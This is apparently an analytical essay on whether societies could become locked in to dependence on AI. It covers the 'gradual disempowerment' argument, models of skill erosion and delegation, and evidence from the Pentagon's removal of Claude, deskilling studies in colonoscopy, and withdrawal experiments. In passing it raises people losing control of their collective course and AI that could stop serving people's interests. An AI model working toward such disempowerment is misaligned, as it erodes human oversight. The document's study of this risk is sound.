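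The shocks also differed in length. Germany was divided for more than forty years, long enough for airlines and passengers to shift to Frankfurt, whereas the heaviest bombing of Japan lasted months. Bleakley and Lin add that natural conditions vary more across Japan than across the flat region they studied. History probably matters more where several sites are about equally good than where one is much better. Still, the Japanese cities are a reason not to assume that every large disruption will permanently change an economy's course.

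### Engines and fuel prices

Inventors may also keep to a path because they build on what they already know. Aghion and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using car-industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars "clean" and patents for internal combustion engines "dirty". Firms that had mostly worked on dirty technology tended to continue with it, and the knowledge that inventors around them had accumulated also influenced their direction.

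Fuel prices could change that direction. When fuel prices, including tax, were 10% higher, firms filed roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones (elasticities of about 1 and −0.6). A firm's past therefore influenced its research but did not determine it. The same feedback that holds firms to combustion engines can later favour electric ones, since each clean patent adds knowledge that makes the next one easier.

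Patent counts show the direction of research, but they cannot show that the combustion engine is the worse technology. The case that it is worse rests largely on the harm its exhaust does to people other than the driver. A buyer who ignores this harm may be right that a petrol car is the better purchase, and a manufacturer that sells to such buyers has little reason to sponsor the alternative. A fuel tax can give it one, even if everyone in the industry already knows which engine pollutes less.

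## Arguments and models that apply lock-in to AI

No society has yet come to depend on AI throughout and then tried to give it up, so the claim that people could lose control in this way rests mainly on argument and mathematical models. Put together from several writers' versions, the argument runs:

1. Each person, firm or government gains by handing work to AI.
2. Handing work over wears away the skills, staff and institutions that used to do it.
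3. Going back therefore gets more expensive the longer the arrangement lasts.
4. Nobody can go back alone, because everyone else has arranged their work around AI.
5. So people can lose control of their collective course without anybody having decided to give it up.

The conclusion is only that people can lose control of AI through lock-in, which need not be bad. A pessimist therefore needs the further premise that people will at some point have good reason to want to go back.

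The claim that nobody can give up AI alone could be true because firms fear that rivals who still use it would undercut them, or because their customers and suppliers have built their own work around it.

### Losing leverage as well as skill

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) supply most of these premises in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect competition to make it hard for companies and governments to avoid delegating to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight would be slower than one that does not, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers would fall behind one that uses AI. AI is also easier to scale, since a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power but needs years to train each human expert.

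Kulveit and colleagues argue that skills could start to disappear before AI can replace them, a process they call "anticipatory disinvestment". For example, a student who expects AI to take over translation may never train as a translator, even if AI translations are still poor. Publishers then find fewer translators and have a reason to use AI sooner. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some parts of cultural life may become accessible only through AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

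They say less about how hard relearning would be. They expect the change to be irreversible mostly because people would lose bargaining power, an argument that goes beyond lock-in. Governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines for policing would need its citizens less. People could lose influence even if they kept all their skills, because nobody would need to hire them.

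Their historical evidence is the *rentier state*, a government that is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxes. Such governments tend to be less answerable to the public. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the effect may depend on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules and changing public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it at a time when it no longer needs their taxes.

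In this account, competition alone would lead people to hand work over to AI. Lock-in explains why they might be unable to take it back even if the competition stopped.

### Resistance and pace

Jedlička accepts path dependence as a real mechanism, but he accuses Kulveit and colleagues, among others, of determinism because they count only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that job losses can also give people a reason to organise, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America, which sought protective rules on AI in 2023. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organise more effectively than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals.

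The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the problem and stop it, and they discuss possible remedies at length. But they mostly explain why resistance would fail and say little about how a strike, an election or a revolt might go. Jedlička is right that a forecast covering decades needs more than that.

His examples do not show that resistance would succeed. He grants that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. He also imagines "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs depend on AI companies and who would defend the industry politically, making it harder to end dependence on AI. He concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that a slow decline could last a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

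If the premises about decaying skills are right, resistance is most likely to work early, when the harm is hardest to see. Claims handlers, for example, can strike while their company still needs them, but not after they have all left. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds under different rules. This could make adoption easier to reverse, because a country that had kept its skills could teach one that had lost them.

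In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also reject technological determinism, which they define as the view that superintelligence will transform society by removing every bottleneck. They consider AI transformative but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. They want serious institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital would be resilient in this sense if it could keep treating patients when its AI failed.

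If they are right, people have more time to notice a problem and respond. But the same bottlenecks would slow a return to working without AI. An insurer that takes eight years to put AI into its claims department might need as long to rebuild the department. Slow change can also hide the loss of skills, because retirements without replacement draw less attention than dismissals. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Societies depend heavily on both, so AI could be normal and still be very hard to give up.

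### A model of forgotten skills

In Arthur's model, buyers never return to the older technology, such as the horse-drawn buggy, so the model could not show how people come to depend on its replacement. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, built a model in which people can return to the old way of doing things but gradually forget how.

Each person does the same job, either unaided or with AI. Unaided work earns the worker's skill, a number between 0 and 1. AI-assisted work earns an amount *b*, which is the same for everybody. Skill grows with unaided practice and fades with use of AI. Lambiotte suggests, for illustration, that people might reconsider how they work about once a week. On that timescale, the default settings give these skill levels:

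| Weeks | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who works unaided | 0 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Expert who uses AI | 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

When people reconsider, each looks at one other person at random. If that person works the other way, the chance of copying them is 50% if both earn the same, and it rises or falls by 4 percentage points for every 0.1 that the other person earns more or less.

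If everyone starts as an expert and one person tries AI, that person earns *b* and everyone else earns 1. AI use spreads only if *b* is above 1, meaning that using AI earns more than expert work.

Going back is much harder. Suppose everyone uses AI, nobody has any skill left, and *b* is 0.6. One person, whom Lambiotte calls a *holdout*, starts working unaided. After a week she earns 0.18. If she reconsiders then, she has a 67% chance of returning to AI, while an AI user who looks at her has a 33% chance of joining her. About one AI user looks at each holdout per week, so most holdouts give up before recruiting anyone. Anyone they do recruit also starts with no skill.

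Lambiotte shows that unaided work spreads through a fully AI-dependent population only if a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she lasts, is greater than *b*, the value of AI-assisted work relative to expert work. With the default settings, this happens only when *b* is below about 0.32. When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, a population stays as it started, whether expert or dependent on AI.

If people never forgot anything, both thresholds would be 1. Relearning twice as fast raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not affect that threshold, because a fully dependent population has already forgotten everything, but it does affect the earlier shift into dependence. When *b* is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the population tips towards full dependence once about 59% of people use AI. If skills fade twice as fast, it tips at 48%.

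Whether a population ends up relying on AI depends partly on how skill is divided between AI users and non-users. Lambiotte simulated populations that began with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, with each person either an expert or wholly unskilled. If all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts, the population returns to unaided work. If 20% of the non-users and 77% of the AI users are experts, everyone ends up using AI. A non-user's skill counts for about three times as much as that of an AI user, whose skill keeps fading until they return to unaided work. A survey that found many skilled AI users could therefore be falsely reassuring.

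Lambiotte reports that other models from 2026 also produce tipping points. One treats dependence on AI like an epidemic, with people moving between independence, use and dependence.

### A temporary price cut

To study changes in price, Lambiotte gives people a 2% chance of choosing at random each time they reconsider, so some people are always trying the less popular way of working. This narrows the range in which both outcomes are stable to 0.48–0.82.

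The simulation starts with *b* at 0.6 and nearly everyone working unaided. AI then becomes much cheaper, which raises *b* to 1.2, and later the old price returns. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations of 10,000 people for each length of price cut. When the cut lasted 15 weeks, every population went back to working mostly unaided. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30% of the populations were still mostly using AI 400 weeks after the price rose again, and when it lasted 17 weeks, all of them were. People in the populations that kept using AI earned about 0.6 from a job that had once earned them nearly 1.

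The price cut has to last longer when people forget more slowly. It takes about 37 weeks if skills fade at a quarter of the default speed, and about 11 weeks if they fade at four times the default speed.

In Lambiotte's model only the AI could have an owner, so the sponsor that the sceptics expect to rescue the better technology could instead promote the worse one. A company could cut its price for four months, raise it again until *b* was just above 0.48, and keep most of its customers, even though they would all be better off if none of them had started using the AI.

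Gradual changes in AI's value can also have this effect. In another set of simulations, *b* rose steadily from 0.1 to 1.2, stayed there for a while and then fell back. When the rise and the fall each took about two years, adoption passed one half as *b* rose to 1.11 and dropped below one half only after *b* fell to 0.19. When each took about 70 years, the figures were 0.86 and 0.45. The slow pace that Kapoor and colleagues expect would therefore make the change easier to reverse, but not fully reversible.

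### Impatient imitators

These results depend above all on how people in the model decide. They compare their current earnings with someone else's and don't consider what they would earn after some practice. Anyone who did would give up AI. With *b* at 0.6, a person who gave up AI and kept practising would earn less than before for nearly five weeks. She would make up the loss after about 11 weeks and then stay ahead, with her earnings approaching 1.

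She would not need anyone to join her either, because in this version of the model nobody's earnings depend on what others do. Users stay because they are impatient, even though each would gain by leaving, so this is not lock-in in the strict sense.

Patience helps less when a skill takes longer to learn. If the five weeks in the example were five years, she would need about 11 years to make up the loss, and few people could afford that. A network effect could also make it pointless for one person to give up AI alone. Suppose an expert who worked unaided among AI users could earn only 0.5, because customers had come to expect a reply within seconds. Even someone with perfect foresight would then keep using AI and earning 0.6. Adding such an effect would bring the model much closer to the premise that nobody can go back alone.

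Lambiotte also assumes that people are identical, that anyone can observe anyone else, and that practice alone can restore any skill, though a real surgeon would also need patients and a teacher. The model has no employers, governments or elections, and Lambiotte did not fit it to data, so 0.32 and 17 weeks are not estimates for any real occupation. Both outcomes remain possible when people copy only those who earn more, but the thresholds change.

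Two changes to the assumptions make dependence less likely. The first is that AI-assisted work loses value as more people use the same tools and produce similar results. If universal use lowers its value by 0.3, dependent workers with *b* at 0.6 earn only 0.3 each, which is low enough for holdouts to spread. Jedlička wants forecasters to include this kind of opposing feedback. The second is that experts get more out of AI than novices do. When Lambiotte added 40% of each AI user's skill to that user's earnings, the range of *b* in which both outcomes were stable shrank from 0.24 to 0.05. Dependence is therefore most likely with tools that work as well for people who know nothing about the job as they do for experts.

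### Work that nobody checks

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who all use AI but differ in how carefully they check its output. Hila keeps Arthur's bonus for every earlier adopter but replaces the fixed part of each user's payoff with the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *n* is the number of people who work the same way, *P* is the quality of their work, *C* is the effort and *r* is the bonus per person. Hila assumes that once enough people delegate without checking, *P* falls as *n* rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

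Some invented figures show what can follow. Suppose there are 100 people. Unchecked work takes 1 unit of effort, and its quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.06 for each person who delegates. Checked work has a quality of 11 but takes 2 units of effort. The bonus is 0.02 for each person who works the same way. One person then gets:

| What the other 99 do | If she delegates | If she checks |
|---|---|---|
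| All check | 9.96 | 7.50 |
| All delegate | 6.00 | 5.52 |

She does better by delegating, no matter what the others do, and so does everyone else. So they all delegate and end up with 6, when they could have had 7.5. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off.

Hila calls the outcome "delegation lock-in", but the example is a prisoner's dilemma, which is closer to competitive pressure than to lock-in. People in it would start delegating even if everyone had checked carefully the day before, so history makes no difference. An auditor could fix the problem at any time by fining people 3 for unchecked work, because everyone would then do better by checking. History would matter only if people who had delegated for years could no longer check, and then the fine would come too late.

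Hila expects institutions to develop such rules, including audits and requirements to show where a result came from. Even without them, a minority who care about understanding or accuracy may keep checking results and prevent the whole population from delegating blindly. The model is a framework for thinking about these possibilities, and Hila does not estimate how fast quality falls in any real profession, or whether it falls at all.

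### Stuck with too little AI

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) presents a model of health care in which the population gets stuck with too little AI adoption. The main example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can use it to save some time without changing anything else. The larger benefits come only if a clinic reorganises its appointments around the time saved, and one doctor cannot do that while the booking system and everyone else's timetable stay the same.

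Suppose, again with invented figures, that using the scribe for notes brings a doctor 3 and costs 1, for a net gain of 2. Reorganising her work costs another 5 and brings her 2 directly, plus 6 as her share of the clinic's gains if enough colleagues do the same. She therefore loses 3 if she reorganises alone and gains 3 if everyone does. A clinic in which every doctor uses the scribe only for notes will stay as it is, although all the doctors would be better off if they reorganised together. The problem would not be visible in official figures, which would show that every doctor had adopted the tool.

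Distrust can make reorganising harder. A hospital may promise doctors a share of the gains and then keep more for itself, and larger gains make this more tempting. Doctors who expect this won't reorganise, so the hospital never gets a chance to prove them wrong. Ercole recommends fixing the doctors' share by contract, moving whole teams at once, and paying early adopters only until enough doctors have switched for the change to sustain itself. In the example, a doctor who went first would need a subsidy of 5.

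Ercole and Lambiotte both describe people who imitate their more successful colleagues, and both find two stable outcomes, but they worry about opposite ones. This is partly because Ercole assumes that full adoption is best for the health system, while Lambiotte's price-cut example uses a value of *b* at which AI-assisted work is worth less than expert work. In Ercole's model, once a clinic has reorganised, its staff forget the old routines and the new ones become permanently easier to adopt. In Lambiotte's, forgetting keeps people from going back. Both could be right about the same clinic, which might struggle for years to adopt AI properly and then be unable to manage without it.

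Ercole's model also casts doubt on the premise that every adopter gains by handing work over. In the model, doctors gain from small uses of AI but lose from large ones unless others adopt them too. Where that is true, dependence may take longer to develop than the argument suggests.

### Wealth and control

Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether any of these outcomes is a remediable inefficiency. Someone worried about losing control of AI might reply that this question only addresses wealth. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer from investments or government payments but make fewer of the important decisions. Someone who judged that society by income alone would find nothing to remedy.

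The sceptics reply that economists count anything people would pay for as a gain, which can include control. People who value being able to overrule a machine should be willing to give up some income for it, and if they are not, perhaps they do not value it very much.

That is correct as economic theory, but individuals can't easily buy control on their own. Suppose each of ten million people would pay £5 a year to keep a team of officials who could run the benefits system without AI. The team is worth £50 million a year to them and costs £20 million. Nobody will pay £20 million alone, and each person would rather let the others pay. Losing the team would be a remediable inefficiency by the sceptics' test, but only if a government could collect the money. Liebowitz and Margolis could accept this example and keep their position, because it concerned markets.

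A harder problem is that people who lose income and political influence along with control will have less to offer for regaining control, however much they want it. A test based on willingness to pay would then count their loss as small because they had become poor.

### Who would pay for human competence

Human skill may also lack anyone with a reason to sponsor it, whereas an AI company can profit from a discount that brings in new users. An employer that trains people to work without AI may lose them to a competitor, as employers of typists could, and much of the benefit of having people who can check AI's work goes to people other than the employer. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about anticipatory disinvestment, fewer people will also pay for their own training.

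The sceptics could reply that someone will pay if the skill is valuable enough, and in Lambiotte's example they would be right, because experts earn 1 and AI users earn 0.6. A firm that had kept its experts would do better than its competitors. A school could lend people enough to live on while they retrained, and they could repay the loan from their higher earnings. The school would not have to persuade anyone else to switch.

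This reply works only where people are still better at the job than AI. If AI does the work better than any expert, a firm that keeps its experts loses money, and a school can't collect from its graduates' higher earnings because training no longer raises them. Kulveit and colleagues fear this situation most. Human skill would then be worth preserving as a backup in case AI failed or stopped serving people's interests, but a competitor has little to gain from a backup until it is needed.

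Insurers might have more reason to pay to keep staff able to work without AI. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of a long AI outage, which would cost £10 million if its staff could not work without AI and £2 million if they could. Keeping them in practice reduces the expected loss by £160,000 a year, and an insurer could lower the hospital's premium by up to that amount. But an insurer benefits only from preventing losses that its policies cover. It might refuse to cover a failure that hit every hospital at once, and ordinary policies would not cover the public's loss of influence over its institutions.

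Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments tax the revenue AI generates and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a measure costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that pay for it may fall behind others. Governments may also lose interest in keeping their citizens capable as they come to need them less.

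Still, governments already pay to maintain skills they hope not to use, such as those of soldiers in peacetime. Soldiers can train in exercises, but claims handlers and doctors learn largely from real cases. Anyone paying to preserve these skills would have to reserve some cases for people instead of AI, and some claimants and patients would have to accept slower service.

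## What has been observed where AI is in use

AI has been in everyday use long enough that some people have had to stop using it. How hard they found this depended on whether they were giving up one company's model, a technical design shared by a whole field, or AI altogether.

### A government changes supplier

The US Department of Defense is the clearest case of a large organisation removing an AI model it relied on. In July 2025 it gave contracts to four AI companies, but by February 2026, of their models, only Anthropic's Claude was running on its classified networks. A defense official told Defense One (2026) that this was partly because Anthropic's tools had been the easiest to deploy there.

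Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes". In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Most had to stop immediately, but according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

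Many insiders expected the Pentagon to struggle to stop using Claude. The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that staff and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. The Pentagon did not know how much it used Claude and was reportedly asking its commands to find out. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, predicted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

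The removal took a little over seven months. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October the department had stopped using Claude. The department missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained the model, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven intelligence platform had used Claude, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

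Both men had reasons to say that the switch went well. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells the platform. Conditions were also favourable, because one authority could order everybody to move and a replacement was available at once. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Even so, the department replaced a model its own staff preferred, in about half the time Saunders had predicted for certification alone.

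Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the department now uses several, which should make the next change easier. But the department is no less reliant on AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

### Customers and copies

Ordinary businesses seem to change suppliers less abruptly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had switched to another supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. But Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. Both findings can be true if companies give new projects to a new supplier but keep old ones with the current supplier. A supplier can then lose its lead quickly,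 as the leaders in spreadsheets and word processors did, even though existing projects are somewhat hard to move.

Some individual users are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they thought of GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign to keep it. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of people. These users could not keep the model in service themselves because only OpenAI had a copy.

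A company that downloads a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can keep running the model even if the developer raises prices or suddenly retires it. This also makes the model harder for a government to remove. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that many American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

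This is a forecast by people who want early action, and the Pentagon's experience is a reason to doubt it for any one organisation. It is more plausible for the whole economy. The Pentagon had one chain of command and eventually a list of the systems that used Claude, but nobody has such a list for thousands of private firms. Some of them will have retrained a Chinese model on their own data or bought software that contains one. The firms would also have to find a replacement as cheap as the original.

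### Rewriting software in days

AI can also make it easier to leave other technologies. Programmers often keep an old programming language because rewriting everything that uses it would take too much work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to the language Rust. Porting about 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

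GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November 2026, one engineer did most of the work with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

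Both companies have an interest in showing off AI programming, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. Rewriting a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. Many switching costs involve work that Claude could not have done, such as retraining the typists of 1900 or persuading the neighbours of a South Carolina railway to move their rails. But where the cost of leaving a technology is mostly the cost of writing code, these projects suggest that it has fallen a great deal, which strengthens the sceptics' case about lock-in to a version.

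The new code may create a new dependence. If a careful engineer can read and understand 300 lines an hour, reading all of Bun's code once would take nearly 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. A small team that ports a program that size in 11 days therefore cannot know it as well as people who wrote it by hand. If the team then needs AI to fix the code, it has replaced its dependence on a language with a dependence on AI, though not necessarily on Claude, since a rival's model can edit Rust too.

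In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects path dependence of this kind. She argues that as AI takes over more of the work of making software, it matters more who controls the models, computing infrastructure and knowledge needed to produce it. She is partly concerned that Germany and Europe could lose the ability to develop and check their own software. Neither rewrite is old enough to test this. A useful test would be to time the maintainers, a few years from now, as they try to fix a serious fault without AI.

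### The hardware lottery

AI researchers may themselves be locked in to certain designs. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the late 1980s, but processors then did calculations largely one after another, and neural networks need huge numbers of them done at once. Progress came when researchers began using graphics chips, or GPUs, developed for video games. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

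The feedback resembles the kind Arthur described. Researchers choose ideas that run well on the chips they have, and chip makers then improve their chips for those ideas. An idea that needs a different kind of chip looks slow in tests, so few people work on it and nobody builds the chip. Hooker feared that the problem was getting worse, because companies were designing chips more narrowly for neural networks.

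Since then, alternatives to Nvidia's dominant GPUs have done fairly well. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, called TPUs. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. Such companies can afford engineers to adapt their software to each chip, which a university laboratory usually cannot. But these chips are all built to multiply large grids of numbers quickly, so moving from Nvidia to Google does not make it easier for a laboratory to pursue an idea that needs some other operation.

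Something similar has happened with model designs. Most language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017 that compares each word, or piece of a word, with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao proposed Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead, so doubling the length only doubles the work. They had to write special code to make it fast on GPUs. In 2024 they reworked it so that most of the calculation became multiplication of large grids of numbers, and the central part ran two to eight times faster. The speedup came from a better fit with existing chips, as Hooker would have predicted.

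Several companies have since combined the two designs. Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot all released models in 2025 in which most layers use a running summary or a similar method and the rest make the transformer's comparisons. So the transformer has not completely displaced other designs, but those that spread did so by suiting the same chips and often by being combined with it in one model. It is as hard to establish whether researchers missed a much better design as it was for nuclear reactors, because nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives.

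This kind of lock-in affects which AI people get and who profits from it. It has little effect on whether people could do without AI, except that a cheaper design would probably lead them to use more of it.

### Whether skills fade and return

The argument about losing control depends more on what happens to people's skills. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record how often doctors find abnormalities. During a colonoscopy, an *endoscopist* uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

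Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun routinely using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about one-fifth. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as a signal to investigate further, since a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. For example, the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first.

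The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided work got worse. To find out what happens once the AI is gone, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

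| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences in the patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no difference between these doctors' rates before and after the period with AI, though the unadjusted rate was higher afterwards. They also found no significant change among the experienced doctors, and concluded that using AI had neither taught the doctors anything lasting nor reduced their skill.

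They suggest that the Polish decline may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That is possible, but the trial does not show a recovery, because no loss had been measured in the first place. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The estimates are also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss.

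Training with AI may help doctors learn colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who learned without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in their talent could explain the result.

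Randomized experiments give firmer evidence of cause, though they cover very short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems to solve. Half could ask an AI assistant that already had the answers. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

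That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved too few of the early problems, a test that weak students could pass only with an AI's help. In a second experiment with 585 people, they screened everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so existing differences between these groups may explain part of the result.

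The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The people without AI had more practice by the end, so the experiment shows a failure to gain skill. That matters most for beginners. An experienced claims handler who gets rusty might recover with some practice, but one who learned the job with AI has no earlier skill to recover.

A manager who sees only work done with AI might not notice that employees' own skills have weakened. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not account for the whole gap. Either way, those who asked for help consistently did better with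 AI than they could alone, so an employer judging by those results would overestimate their skill.

None of these studies measured how long lost skill takes to return, which in Lambiotte's model most affects whether people can go back. Measuring it would require following the same workers through a year or more of heavy AI use and then a long period without it.

### A few days or weeks without AI

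Italy had something like a national withdrawal of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI made it unavailable there for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their paper, *Beyond Code* (2025), reports no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italian developers' output.

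*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 36,000 users, less experienced developers produced more and better work during a ban on ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. The review adds that not all of the users had used ChatGPT before the ban and that some could have got round it. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when the model was much weaker and hardly anyone had reorganised their work around it. The result is good evidence that withdrawal is easy early on, but weak evidence of how it would affect a developer in 2026 whose team has handed most of its coding to AI agents.

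Three years later, heavy users found a shorter break much harder. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people in South Korea to go four working days without language models and keep a diary. The participants underestimated how long tasks would take, and some put work off until the study was over or accepted a lower standard. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not much want to learn.

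The participants also described pressure from other people. A graduate student's professor had told him to use a language model for paperwork, and several participants thought that anyone who abstained would fall behind. This fits the premise that nobody can easily give up AI alone, though the pressure sounds more like competition than incompatible ways of working. Without AI, some participants understood their work better and felt that it was more their own, and two found colleagues more helpful than the AI.

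Oh and colleagues recruited people who already scored as dependent on AI, and six of the ten were students, so the group does not represent workers in general. Four days without AI is long enough to annoy people but too short for them to relearn a skill, and they have no reason to try when they know they will soon have the AI back.

### How far use and opposition have spread

Most American businesses do not use AI, so they could still do without it. A quarter use it, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). Lock-in to dependence on AI is therefore more likely to appear first in a few industries than across the whole economy.

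The figure is only a rough guide. It counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that has closed a department and uses AI instead. It also leaves out indirect dependence, such as that of a builder who does not use AI but whose insurer cannot process claims without it. A better measure would be the share of firms that could still do their essential work after a month without AI, but adoption surveys do not cover that.

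Jedlička argued that forecasters should expect people to resist, and some already are. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results overstate opposition in the country as a whole. But they show that people can act together against part of the AI industry while it is still growing.

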